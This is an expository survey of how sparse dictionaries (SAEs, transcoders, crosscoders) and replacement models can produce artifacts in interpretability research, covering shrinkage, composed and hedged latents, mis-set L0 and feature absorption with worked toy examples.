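# Artifacts of Sparse Dictionaries and Replacement Models in Interpretability Research

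## How sparse dictionaries and replacement models stand in for a network

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its weights and its activations, the numbers that pass through it. Since about 2023, much of this work has involved training a second, simpler model on the network's activations and studying that instead. One such model is a sparse dictionary, which rewrites the activations as short sums of reusable parts. A replacement model uses such parts in place of some of the network's own layers. Both are easier to read than the network, but they also have properties that come from their own training and construction, and researchers can easily mistake these for properties of the network.

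### The network under study

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Every layer adds something to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its passage through one layer as

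h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation. Because everything adds, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus whatever the earlier layers wrote.

The attention part moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that token and the earlier ones. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the token's vector. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to map it into a wider space of neurons, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream.

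Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here means a property that the network itself represents or uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features, each either 0 or 1 and seldom 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂ is wrong only when both features are 1, because h is then 0 and both seem absent. This error matters less as the features become rarer. A purely linear decoder does much worse, recovering at most half of each feature's variance however rare the features become.

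Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons that mix concepts do not prove it. Shi and colleagues show why with an example in which two orthogonal feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the directions are still orthogonal.

### Four kinds of dictionary

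If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, one can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. It reads an activation x at one place in the network and predicts that same activation:

z = σ(Ex + b), x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder E, the offset b and the nonlinear function σ turn x into a list of latent activations z, most of them zero. Each latent has a decoder direction, which is one column of D. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus a constant c. There are usually several times as many latents as x has dimensions.

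Take a toy activation of three numbers, x = (3.0, 1.2, 0.3), and let the offsets be zero. Suppose the dictionary has a latent A with decoder direction (1, 0, 0) and a latent B with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), both of length one. If A is active at 2.0 and B at 1.5, the reconstruction is

2.0 · (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.9, 1.2, 0)

and the reconstruction error is the remainder, (0.1, 0, 0.3). Two latents are active on this token; the average of that count over many tokens is the dictionary's L0. A researcher would then look up which texts activate A and B, give each a label, and describe the activation as "A plus B". The remainder gets no label.

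Papers differ in what they call these units. Shi and colleagues call them "latents" because the method has yet to establish that the units match the network's features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call them "features" because they think the word better captures the computational role of a transcoder's units.

A transcoder has almost the same formula and a different target. It reads the input x of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output y:

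ŷ = Dσ(Ex + b) + c

A transcoder replaces an MLP with a wider one in which few neurons are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. The comparison is not settled, however. Shi and colleagues report that the team behind Gemma Scope, an open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs at six layers. Both groups name unequal tuning as a possible reason.

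What makes transcoders attractive is the arithmetic between layers. Suppose latent i in an earlier layer has activation zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, and latent j in a later layer has encoder direction eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to the input of j, through the residual stream, is

zᵢ · ⟨dᵢ, eⱼ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The first factor depends on the text; the second is a fixed number that anyone can compute from the weights. With SAEs the same path would run through the MLP's own nonlinearity and no such fixed number would exist. Shi and colleagues attach a warning to this result, though. The fixed number is a property of the transcoder, and it describes the network only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP. Nobody has carried a bound on that approximation error through to the attributions.

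When each latent writes only to the layer at which it reads, researchers speak of a per-layer transcoder (PLT). In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ therefore collects contributions from every layer up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) z(1) + D(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

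Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Replacing the MLP layers with the CLT gives the replacement model, which leaves attention unchanged. They also build a local replacement model for each prompt by freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from the original run and adding the reconstruction errors back as constants. Its outputs then match those of the original exactly. An attribution graph shows the linear effects inside this local model, from the tokens through the active latents (and the error nodes that hold the constants) to the output logits, the scores used to choose the next token.

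The crosscoder has one shared set of latent activations and a separate decoder for each thing it reconstructs:

z = σ(E(1)x(1) + … + E(L)x(L) + b), x̂(ℓ) = D(ℓ)z + c(ℓ)

The inputs x(1) to x(L) may be activations from several layers of one network, so that a single latent can represent a property that persists across layers. They may also come from two networks, such as a model before and after further training. If a latent's decoder vector has a large norm for one network and a norm near zero for the other, the latent appears to represent something that only the first network has.

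### The training objective

All four come out of the same kind of optimisation. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

‖target − prediction‖² + λ · (sparsity term)

averaged over a large sample of tokens, with the number λ setting the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. In the version that Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses, the sparsity term is the sum of the latent activations, and each decoder direction must have length one. Without that constraint training could shrink all the activations and lengthen the directions to match. The prediction would stay the same and the sparsity term would fall for no gain in sparsity.

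Researchers want to minimise the number of active latents. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains these dictionaries, can't do this directly because a small change in an activation almost never changes the count. Most design differences between dictionaries are ways around this problem. The L1 penalty replaces the count with the sum of the activations. This gives gradient descent a usable slope everywhere, but training can lower the sum by weakening latents as well as by switching them off. A tanh penalty, which Ameisen and colleagues use for their CLTs, levels off once a latent is clearly active, so it is closer to a count.

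JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if its value is below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Developers usually pair it with a penalty on the number of active latents, and use an artificial slope near the threshold so that training can adjust the threshold.

TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token, with k commonly between 32 and 150 according to a survey by Barez and colleagues. A latent can therefore be inactive on a token either because its concept is absent or because k other latents scored higher. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, averaging k per token, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. After training, BatchTopK replaces the ranking with a single fixed threshold.

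These objectives measure only how closely the prediction matches the target and how sparse the latents are. None of their terms refers to the network's own units. The toy activation above shows how little this constrains the dictionary. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.1, the description "A plus B" has a squared error of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.35, for a total loss of 0.45. Suppose the dictionary also has a latent C whose decoder direction points straight along x. C alone, active at about 3.24, reconstructs x perfectly with a loss of 0.32. This loss is lower even if the network built x by adding two features. Because a dictionary has a limited number of latents, using one for C is worthwhile when A and B often occur together.

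In the extreme case, where two features always occur together in the data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Dorrell derives another constraint from the objective above. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another latent is. So if a network has an animal feature and a dog feature, and the dog feature is active only when the animal feature is, the optimal dictionary cannot contain that pair. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives an example in which sparsity pressure can instead produce one latent for "animal-except-dog" and another for "dog".

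Dorrell applies this to a known effect of training larger SAEs, in which a latent for text in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) is replaced by separate latents for the letters and the digits. Dorrell argues that this split is probably not evidence about whether networks encode hierarchies, because dictionary learning splits hierarchies wherever they occur. The derivation assumes an ideal dictionary without the limits of a real encoder, so it shows the direction in which training pushes SAEs but does not describe every trained SAE. Real SAEs satisfied the conditions on their training dataset but increasingly failed them on data less similar to it.

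Dictionary learning provably finds the true directions under certain conditions, roughly that the directions are close to orthogonal and the features are sparse enough. Barez and colleagues think the first condition is unlikely to hold in large language models. In an ordinary network, nobody can check whether the learned directions are right, because the true ones are unknown. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a network in which each MLP output is by construction a sparse sum of known vectors. The vectors that a transcoder learned from this network were closer to the true ones than an SAE's, with an average cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two directions agree) 52.6 per cent higher. So the choice of tool alone affects how closely the learned vectors match the true ones, at least in a network designed to be decomposable.

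Good scores on other evaluations are weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

### Representation and computation

For SAEs, it may not matter much if the latents are not the network's own units. Olah (2025) takes this position in the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, and asks readers to treat everything in it with low confidence. An SAE models representation. Its latents are a basis, a set of directions for describing what an activation contains, and many bases can describe the same vector. A poor basis may make the network's computation hard to follow in those terms, but as long as the latents are interpretable and account for the activations, "you won't be misled".

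Olah thinks the field, himself included, underrated how much changed with transcoders, which model computation. Two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps. Similarly, a transcoder can have interpretable latents and low error on its training data but compute the MLP's output differently from the MLP itself, so it may give different results on unfamiliar inputs. Olah says such a transcoder lacks mechanistic faithfulness.

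The replacement model's computation can diverge only so far from the network's, because each transcoder has to match the network's true values after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that must agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. But some divergence is still possible. In Olah's toy experiment, a transcoder memorised a repeated data point that the original function did not treat specially.

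Low error at each layer also doesn't show how the replaced layers behave together. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates reconstruction, the fit to each MLP's output, from replacement, the agreement between the whole replacement model and the original. A transcoder can do tolerably on reconstruction but poorly on replacement, and neither measures whether the replacement model computes its output through the same steps as the original.

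The reassuring half of Olah's distinction holds for positive descriptions. If the active latents add up to nearly the whole activation, then the activation contains what they add up to. This does not justify a claim that something is missing. Suppose a researcher using the dictionary with "animal-except-dog" and "dog" latents has labelled the first one "animal". That latent does not activate on a sentence about a dog, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the network is not representing an animal there, even though the dictionary reconstructs the activation well and both latents are interpretable. The animal information is in the decoder direction of the "dog" latent, which a researcher looking for animals might not check.

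In Olah's defense, one could say that the fault lies in the researcher's inference rather than in the basis. That seems right as far as it goes, but researchers routinely treat dictionaries as complete lists of a network's concepts, which the training objective does not guarantee. A concept without its own latent may be spread over more specific latents, merged into a broader one, or left in the reconstruction error, which no latent covers. Claiming that a concept is exclusive to one of two models raises the same problem, because it implies that the concept is absent from the other. Crosscoders add a further difficulty because their sparsity penalty can itself push a latent's decoder direction for one of the models towards zero.

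### Artifacts, and the claims at risk

Dorrell asks whether a strange SAE result reflects the network or "an SAE-imposed distortion". From here on, an artifact is a finding that comes from the tool's objective or construction rather than from the network under study. The finding can still be true of the tool. For example, the "animal" latent does not activate on dogs, and the artifact is the claim about the network that someone bases on this fact.

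An odd-looking latent is not always an artifact. Networks memorise some of their training data, so a transcoder latent that fires on one memorised passage can correctly reflect what the network does. Olah's example is an artifact only because the original function had memorised nothing. A researcher can't tell the two cases apart from the latent alone and has to examine the original network.

Four kinds of claim are exposed to this, and they need different evidence.

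The most common claim about a latent is that it is a unit of the model. This claim often goes unstated, as when a paper reports that a model "has a feature for" something. The usual support is that the latent fires on a recognisable kind of text and that the dictionary reconstructs activations well. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale that separates these two findings from identification, which means recovering the direction itself. Showing that reconstructions can replace activations without harming the network's behaviour is another separate level, and a dictionary can pass that test even if its latents split or merge the real features. The number of latents also does not show how many features the model has. The Gemma Scope release itself says that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

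Researchers usually claim that a model lacks a concept because a latent stayed inactive or because they searched the dictionary and found no latent for the concept. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that finds no circuit for deception in a replacement model, and argue that the team can conclude only that it did not find one there. A quick check is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier for one named concept, on the network's original activations. If the probe succeeds where the latent is inactive, the activations did contain the information. If the probe fails, they may still contain it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In the example of two features sharing one number, a linear probe misses half of what a nonlinear one can recover.

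To claim that only one of two models has a concept, a researcher must show that the concept is present in one and absent from the other, and the evidence for absence is weaker. A decoder direction near zero means that the crosscoder did not use this latent to reconstruct the other model's activations. Other latents may have reconstructed the concept instead, or it may be part of that model's reconstruction error.

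The claim "the model computes the answer this way" needs the strongest evidence, and attribution graphs are built to support such claims. An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, whose outputs match the network's on the prompt being studied because its builders added the errors back, so the match is not evidence for the claim. Ameisen and colleagues state that their replacement model may use different mechanisms from the network. They test it by perturbing the original network along a latent's direction and comparing the effects with those the graph predicts. The results were generally qualitatively consistent, with some deviations. This is the top level of Shi and colleagues' scale, where an account has to predict the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

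## Shrunken, mixed and composed latents: distortions from the training objective

The training loss can make a latent's activation too small. It can also make the latent's decoder direction a sum of several features that often occur together, or mix in part of a feature that has no latent of its own. One can derive these distortions by hand using only one or two features. Researchers have also studied them on synthetic data, where they know the true features.

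### Shrinkage

Suppose a feature is present with strength a, and a latent points exactly along it. With a decoder direction of length one, an activation of z leaves a squared error of (a − z)², and the L1 penalty adds λz:

loss = (a − z)² + λz

The slope of this loss is −2(a − z) + λ, which reaches zero at

z = a − λ/2

For a feature weaker than λ/2, the formula gives a negative number, but activations cannot be negative, so the best available value is 0. The penalty therefore subtracts λ/2 from the activations of stronger features and removes weaker features entirely. With λ = 1, strengths of 3, 0.6 and 0.4 become activations of 2.5, 0.1 and 0. Someone who treated these activations as the feature strengths would think the first feature was 25 times as strong as the second, when it was five times as strong, and that the third was absent.

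Lasso regression in statistics uses the same penalty and has the same effect. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured the effect in SAEs for Pythia-70m, a small language model whose activations have 512 dimensions. The loss they analyse divides the squared error by the number of dimensions d, so a penalty coefficient c reduces each activation by cd/2, or about 0.51 at their coefficient of 0.002. Reconstructions were shorter than the original vectors, as expected when activations are too small. On average, they had 84 to 89 per cent of the original length in five of the six layers and 99.5 per cent in the last.

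To correct the shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, so that each latent still fired on the same tokens, and retrained the decoder and a scale factor for each latent without the sparsity penalty. The squared error fell by about 9 per cent. Substituting SAE reconstructions for the network's activations makes the network worse at predicting text, and this loss, measured as perplexity, fell by 24 per cent. Adjusting the scale factors alone reduced the squared error by 6 per cent and the perplexity loss by 16 per cent. Shrinkage therefore contributed to the error, but most of the error remained after it was corrected.

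The one-feature derivation has no term for how often a feature occurs, yet the size of the correction correlated about as strongly with the logarithm of a latent's frequency (0.79) as with the logarithm of its strength (−0.71). Frequent latents needed more scaling up, and the experiment did not establish why.

In 2024 researchers introduced designs that separate selecting latents from estimating their strengths. A gated SAE uses one transformation to select the active latents and another to set their activations, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the selection. JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active latents has a similar effect. If each active latent adds a fixed λ to the loss, then for a feature of strength a, any activation other than a only adds error, so an active latent takes its full value. Training still drops features weaker than √λ, because switching a latent off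 removes λ from the loss and adds a² in error. TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, regard BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art, so the constant subtraction is largely a problem of older dictionaries. A remnant survives in the JumpReLU recipe they use, which comes from Anthropic and has a tanh penalty. For a decoder direction of length one, the penalty is λ · tanh(cz), where c is now a scale setting, and the best activation is

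z = a − (λc/2) · (1 − tanh²(cz))

The subtraction is largest near zero and falls to one per cent of that size when cz reaches 3. Strong activations are almost unaffected, but weak ones may still be too small.

### Composed latents

A sparsity term can also favour one combined latent over two separate ones, like latent C in the earlier toy activation. Suppose two orthogonal unit-length features, f₁ and f₂, are both present at strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct f₁ + f₂ exactly with activations of 1 and 1, so their L1 sum is 2. A single latent with decoder direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 also reconstructs it exactly, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The combined latent therefore gives a lower loss for any λ above zero. For n such features, the L1 sum is n with separate latents and √n with a combined one.

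Designs that fix shrinkage by replacing L1 with a count of active latents still reward combining features. Combining two active latents into one cuts the count by half, which is a larger proportional reduction than under L1. In a TopK dictionary, it also frees one of the k places for another latent.

A combined latent takes up a place in the dictionary that another feature could have used. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024) describes a dictionary with three latents for three features, where f₁ and f₂ are common and the third is rare. Training might produce one latent for f₁ alone, one for f₂ alone and one for both together, leaving none for the rare feature. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring shrinkage, the combined latent lowers the loss by about 0.059 each time f₁ and f₂ occur together. Leaving out the rare feature raises the loss by 0.9 each time it occurs, because a squared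 error of 1 replaces a penalty of 0.1. Using the third latent for the pair therefore lowers the total loss once the pair is roughly 15 times as common as the rare feature.

The label on a combined latent doesn't show that the latent is combined. An Anthropic dictionary contained a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose and another for "the" in physics writing, and Till suspects that each combines a feature for the word with a feature for the subject. If so, a researcher who treats these latents as units of the network may count many narrow features that the network doesn't have. Till suggests finding latents for the apparent parts, perhaps in another dictionary, and checking whether their directions add up to that of the suspect latent. A match would be good evidence that the latent is a composite, but the network might still use the combination as a unit too.

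Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea with four features in two groups, like two colours and two shapes. Every input contained one feature from each group. A small network compressed each input to two numbers, and the SAEs trained on those. When the two features in an input always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs found even one of the four features. When the strengths were independent, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. Some runs with a high learning rate and a low penalty found single features, but other runs reached a lower loss with pairs.

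Readers objected in the comments that these SAEs may have done nothing wrong. An SAE is trained only on the compressed activations, and the same activations could have come from a different choice of features. In the equal-strength data, every point lies on one of two diagonals, so the pairs describe the data better than the features that the experimenters had in mind. Anders largely accepted this. The objection seems right to me only for data made up entirely of pairs, however, and

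Anders and colleagues also tried a variant where three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, so single features were distinguishable from pairs in the data. SAEs found the single features more often in this variant, but still not reliably.

They also tried Till's proposed remedy, an extra penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. It did not help, but this toy model was a poor test of it. In a plane, the diagonals are perpendicular to each other, as the axes are, so the penalty is the same for both solutions.

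Theory also gives a reason not to expect composites everywhere. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until a tree appears without a sidewalk, because describing it then takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". They prove a general version for activations that are exact sums of at most K features, provided the data contain enough combinations of those features. If a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features but still reproduces every activation, it must use at least 2K latents on some input.

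The theorem limits the damage less than it seems to, because it concerns the largest number of latents active on any one input, while an L1 penalty acts on the average. A dictionary with spare latents can keep "tree" and "sidewalk" and add "sidewalktree" for the common case where both appear.

### Hedging

Mixed latents can arise with no sparsity term at all. Suppose a dictionary has room for a latent for f₁ but not for f₂. The latent fires with activation 1 exactly when f₁ is present, and f₂ accompanies f₁ with probability p. One decoder direction d then has to serve for both f₁ and f₁ + f₂. The direction with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how often each occurs:

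d = (1 − p) · f₁ + p · (f₁ + f₂) = f₁ + p · f₂

With p = 0.3, this is f₁ + 0.3 · f₂. If the latent pointed along f₁ alone, the squared error would be 0 when f₂ is absent and 1 when it is present, an average of 0.30. With the mixed direction, the error is 0.09 when f₂ is absent and 0.49 when it is present, an average of 0.21. The latent fires on the same inputs either way, so the lower loss comes entirely from better reconstruction.

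In practice f₂ also occurs without f₁, say with probability q. The constant c in the SAE's reconstruction then settles at q · f₂, the average of what the latent does not cover, and the best decoder direction becomes

d = f₁ + (p − q) · f₂

A latent therefore gains a positive component of features that occur with its own feature more often than chance, and a negative component of those that occur with it less often than chance. Features that are independent of its own do not change it.

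Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found this pattern in single-latent SAEs trained on two orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the latent learned only f₁, and the constant contained f₂ at a size of 0.2, the probability of f₂. When f₂ was less likely if f₁ was present, the latent had a negative component of f₂. When f₂ occurred only with f₁, in a fifth of the cases where f₁ was present, the latent contained about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁, whereas the formula gives a fifth. This is probably because the real latent fires more strongly when f₂ is also present, while the formula holds its activation at 1.

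A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing in only one case, when f₂ was more likely to occur if f₁ was present but also occurred without it. In that case, a mixed latent fires on some extra inputs, and the penalty increases the loss on those inputs. The stronger penalty did not remove the mixing in a strict hierarchy or between features that tend not to occur together.

Adding latents can prevent hedging. SAEs with a latent for each feature learned the correlated pair correctly. In a strict hierarchy, however, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption, in which the general latent does not fire where the specific one does. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries to prevent absorption, but hedge more because their inner dictionaries are narrow.

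Chanin and colleagues had to look for hedging in language models indirectly. They added 64 latents to trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, then trained these expanded SAEs further, along with copies that had no added latents. If an old latent's decoder direction had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the direction should lose that part. The old directions changed along the new ones more than expected from a comparison with random directions. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

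One added latent fired on HTML code that loads CSS style sheets. The old latent whose component along the new direction shrank most fired on the HTML attribute "rel", which is mainly used to link style sheets. Anyone who had steered the model with the old "rel" latent would also have added some of the CSS direction, and might have attributed the effects of both to "rel". The experiment shows that old latents depend on which other latents are available. It is less direct evidence that each change brought a latent closer to a feature of the network.

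Hedging is easy to overlook because a little of it barely changes a latent's direction. The mixture f₁ + 0.3 · f₂ has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with f₁. A latent can therefore approximately match one feature while containing part of another, which helps to reconcile hedging with another theorem by Peng and colleagues. Under that theorem, dictionaries with too few latents still approximately recover the most common features if their sparsity is well chosen. But when f₁ is mixed with ten other features at 0.3 each, the similarity falls to 0.73.

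### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to use enough of them at once. *Feature Hedging* found that L0 had only a minor effect compared with width. But that test added latents without raising L0, so it may have missed mixing caused by a low L0. Two of the same researchers examined this directly in *Sparse but Wrong* and concluded that setting L0 too low corrupts nearly every latent.

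Suppose, for example, that f₁ and f₂ each have a latent, but only one latent can fire per input. If the f₁ latent is tilted until its direction is proportional to 0.9 · f₁ + 0.1 · f₂, the squared error rises from 0 to about 0.012 when f₁ appears alone. When both features appear and this latent fires, the error falls from 1 to about 0.78. This tilt lowers the average error unless f₁ appears alone more than 18 times as often as it appears with f₂. A small enough tilt lowers the average error at any ratio, because the increase in error shrinks with the square of the tilt, while the decrease shrinks only in proportion to it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum in this situation, so gradient descent moves away from it even if training starts there.

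They confirmed this with five orthogonal features, two of which were active on average. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five. At 1.8, starting from the correct solution, it mixed one feature into the latents for the other four, which were correlated with it. Reversing the correlation made the mixed-in components negative. Uncorrelated features did not mix in this experiment, but the two-feature proof requires only that the features sometimes occur together. That proof assumes an SAE with no constant terms.

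Negative components may be more troublesome than positive ones, since most pairs of topics rarely occur together in language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that has a negative Harry Potter component. A researcher comparing decoder directions could conclude that the network represents the two topics as opposites, when the negative component only reflects which topics appear together in the training text.

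A larger toy model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Papers on new SAE designs usually compare them by plotting reconstruction error against L0, where the correct dictionary would look worse than a corrupted one. Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many of the other latents stayed correct. SAEs that started training with L0 too high and came down to 11 recovered the features, while those that started too low never fully did.

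For real networks, where the true L0 is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions as a diagnostic. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions overlap and the average rises. In the toy models, the average was lowest at the true L0.

The measure had a clear minimum on Llama-3.2-1b and a broad, shallow one on one layer of Gemma-2-2b. In both models, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near that point also did best on sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents. An L0 of 200 is above the usual range for k, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

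They recommend the diagnostic more for ruling out bad L0 values than for finding the best one. It requires training a series of SAEs, and its agreement with sparse probing weakens at high L0. Some of their Gemma results suggest that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU has an advantage because it can learn a separate threshold for each latent. In the toy model, its L0 stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalty strengths.

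The reasoning behind the diagnostic also depends on true features being nearly orthogonal. If a network gives related concepts overlapping directions, a faithful dictionary would reproduce some of that overlap, and the minimum could fall in the wrong place. The measure still roughly worked when the researchers represented the 50 features in only 40 dimensions, but the resulting overlaps were unrelated to meaning.

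### Larger tests with known features

An SAE with the correct width and L0 can still fail to recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random feature directions in only 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained SAEs with the matching width and L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained around 70 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two variants of the data, so the activations in at least that variant contained enough information to find them.

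This seems to conflict with the perfect recovery in the *Sparse but Wrong* toy model. The results probably differ because that model was uncrowded, with 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions. Nobody knows how crowded a real language model is, so it is hard to say which of the two cases it resembles more.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark that combines superposition with correlated and hierarchical features. It reproduced several problems already seen in SAEs for language models, including good reconstruction by poor latents. It also revealed a new problem in Matching Pursuit SAEs, whose encoder selects latents one at a time, each chosen to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. These SAEs reconstructed activations better by exploiting chance overlaps between features, without learning the features. A more powerful encoder can therefore make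 the reconstruction score less informative.

The choice of score matters even when the true features are known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two scores that the benchmark provides for its 16,384 features. One pairs decoder directions with true directions and averages their cosine similarity. The other measures whether each latent fires on the same inputs as its best-matching feature. Neither depends on activation size, so a shrunken latent gets a perfect score on both as long as it still fires whenever its feature is present. The hedged latent from the earlier example, with direction f₁ + 0.3 · f₂, would score 0.96 for direction and 1 for firing.

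## Feature absorption: when a silent latent is read as a missing concept

Absorption produces latents like the earlier "animal-except-dog", which stay inactive on some inputs where their concept is present. It arises when a dictionary has latents for both a general feature and a more specific feature that occurs only with it.

### How the specific latent takes over

Suppose a language model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Their directions, s and n, are orthogonal unit vectors. The relevant part of the model's activation is s on "sofa" and s + n on "snake", because "snake" has both properties. The obvious dictionary has an S latent with decoder direction s and a snake latent with decoder direction n, and both have activation 1 on "snake".

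Two changes make this dictionary sparser. First, the snake latent's decoder direction changes from n to n + s, so this latent alone reconstructs the activation on "snake". Second, the S latent's encoder direction changes from s to s − n, because the latent would otherwise add s a second time on "snake". Its input on "sofa" is still s · (s − n) = 1, but its input on "snake" is now (s + n) · (s − n) = 0, so it stays inactive there. The new dictionary still reconstructs both activations exactly, but it uses one latent on "snake" instead of two.

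Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the effect its name and proved that every step towards it lowers the loss. In their proof the snake latent takes on a fraction δ of s, so its decoder direction is n + δs and the S latent's encoder direction is s − δn. On "snake" the two activations are then 1 and 1 − δ. If a share P of inputs has both features and a share Q has only s, the average L1 sum is

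P(2 − δ) + Q

which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. The proof lets the snake latent's decoder direction grow longer, which exaggerates the saving. If every decoder direction must have length one, the sum on "snake" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). That also falls all the way, from 2 to the √2 of a composed latent, so the conclusion holds.

The hierarchy matters because the altered snake latent adds s every time it fires, which is always correct because "snake" always starts with S. If the snake feature sometimes occurred without s, the reconstruction would contain an s that was not there, with a squared error of 1. Adding n to the S latent instead fails for the same reason, since most words that start with S are not "snake". The result also fits Dorrell's condition on optimal dictionaries, since after absorption the snake latent no longer fires only alongside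 the S latent.

Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in a toy model with four orthogonal features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing on inputs with both, and the decoder direction of the more specific feature's latent became the sum of the two features. The other two features were unaffected. A BatchTopK dictionary, where absorption frees a slot for another latent to fire, showed the same pattern in a slightly larger toy model.

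The general latent does not always switch off completely. The researchers let the general feature vary in strength and tested inputs containing both features. The general latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1 and was inactive when the general feature had strength 0.75. It fired at 1.00 when the general feature appeared alone. A single latent cannot represent two strengths that vary separately, so the general latent supplies part of the difference. The researchers call this partial absorption. It also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one in 5 per cent of cases. The general latent then fired at 0.67 when both were present.

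Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, but these texts can't show where it fails to fire. For the S latent, they would all contain words that start with S. "Snake" would be missing, but so would thousands of S words on which the latent fires more weakly, so its absence would not indicate a failure. The latent has high precision, since nearly everything it fires on starts with S. Its recall, the share of S words on which it fires, is lower, and estimating it requires looking at inputs where the latent is inactive.

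### The first-letter experiments

Measuring recall requires knowing the correct answer for every token, so spelling is a convenient test. Chanin and colleagues gave language models a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked for the first letter of a new word. Most experiments used Gemma-2-2B and all of its Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The researchers also trained their own SAEs on the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

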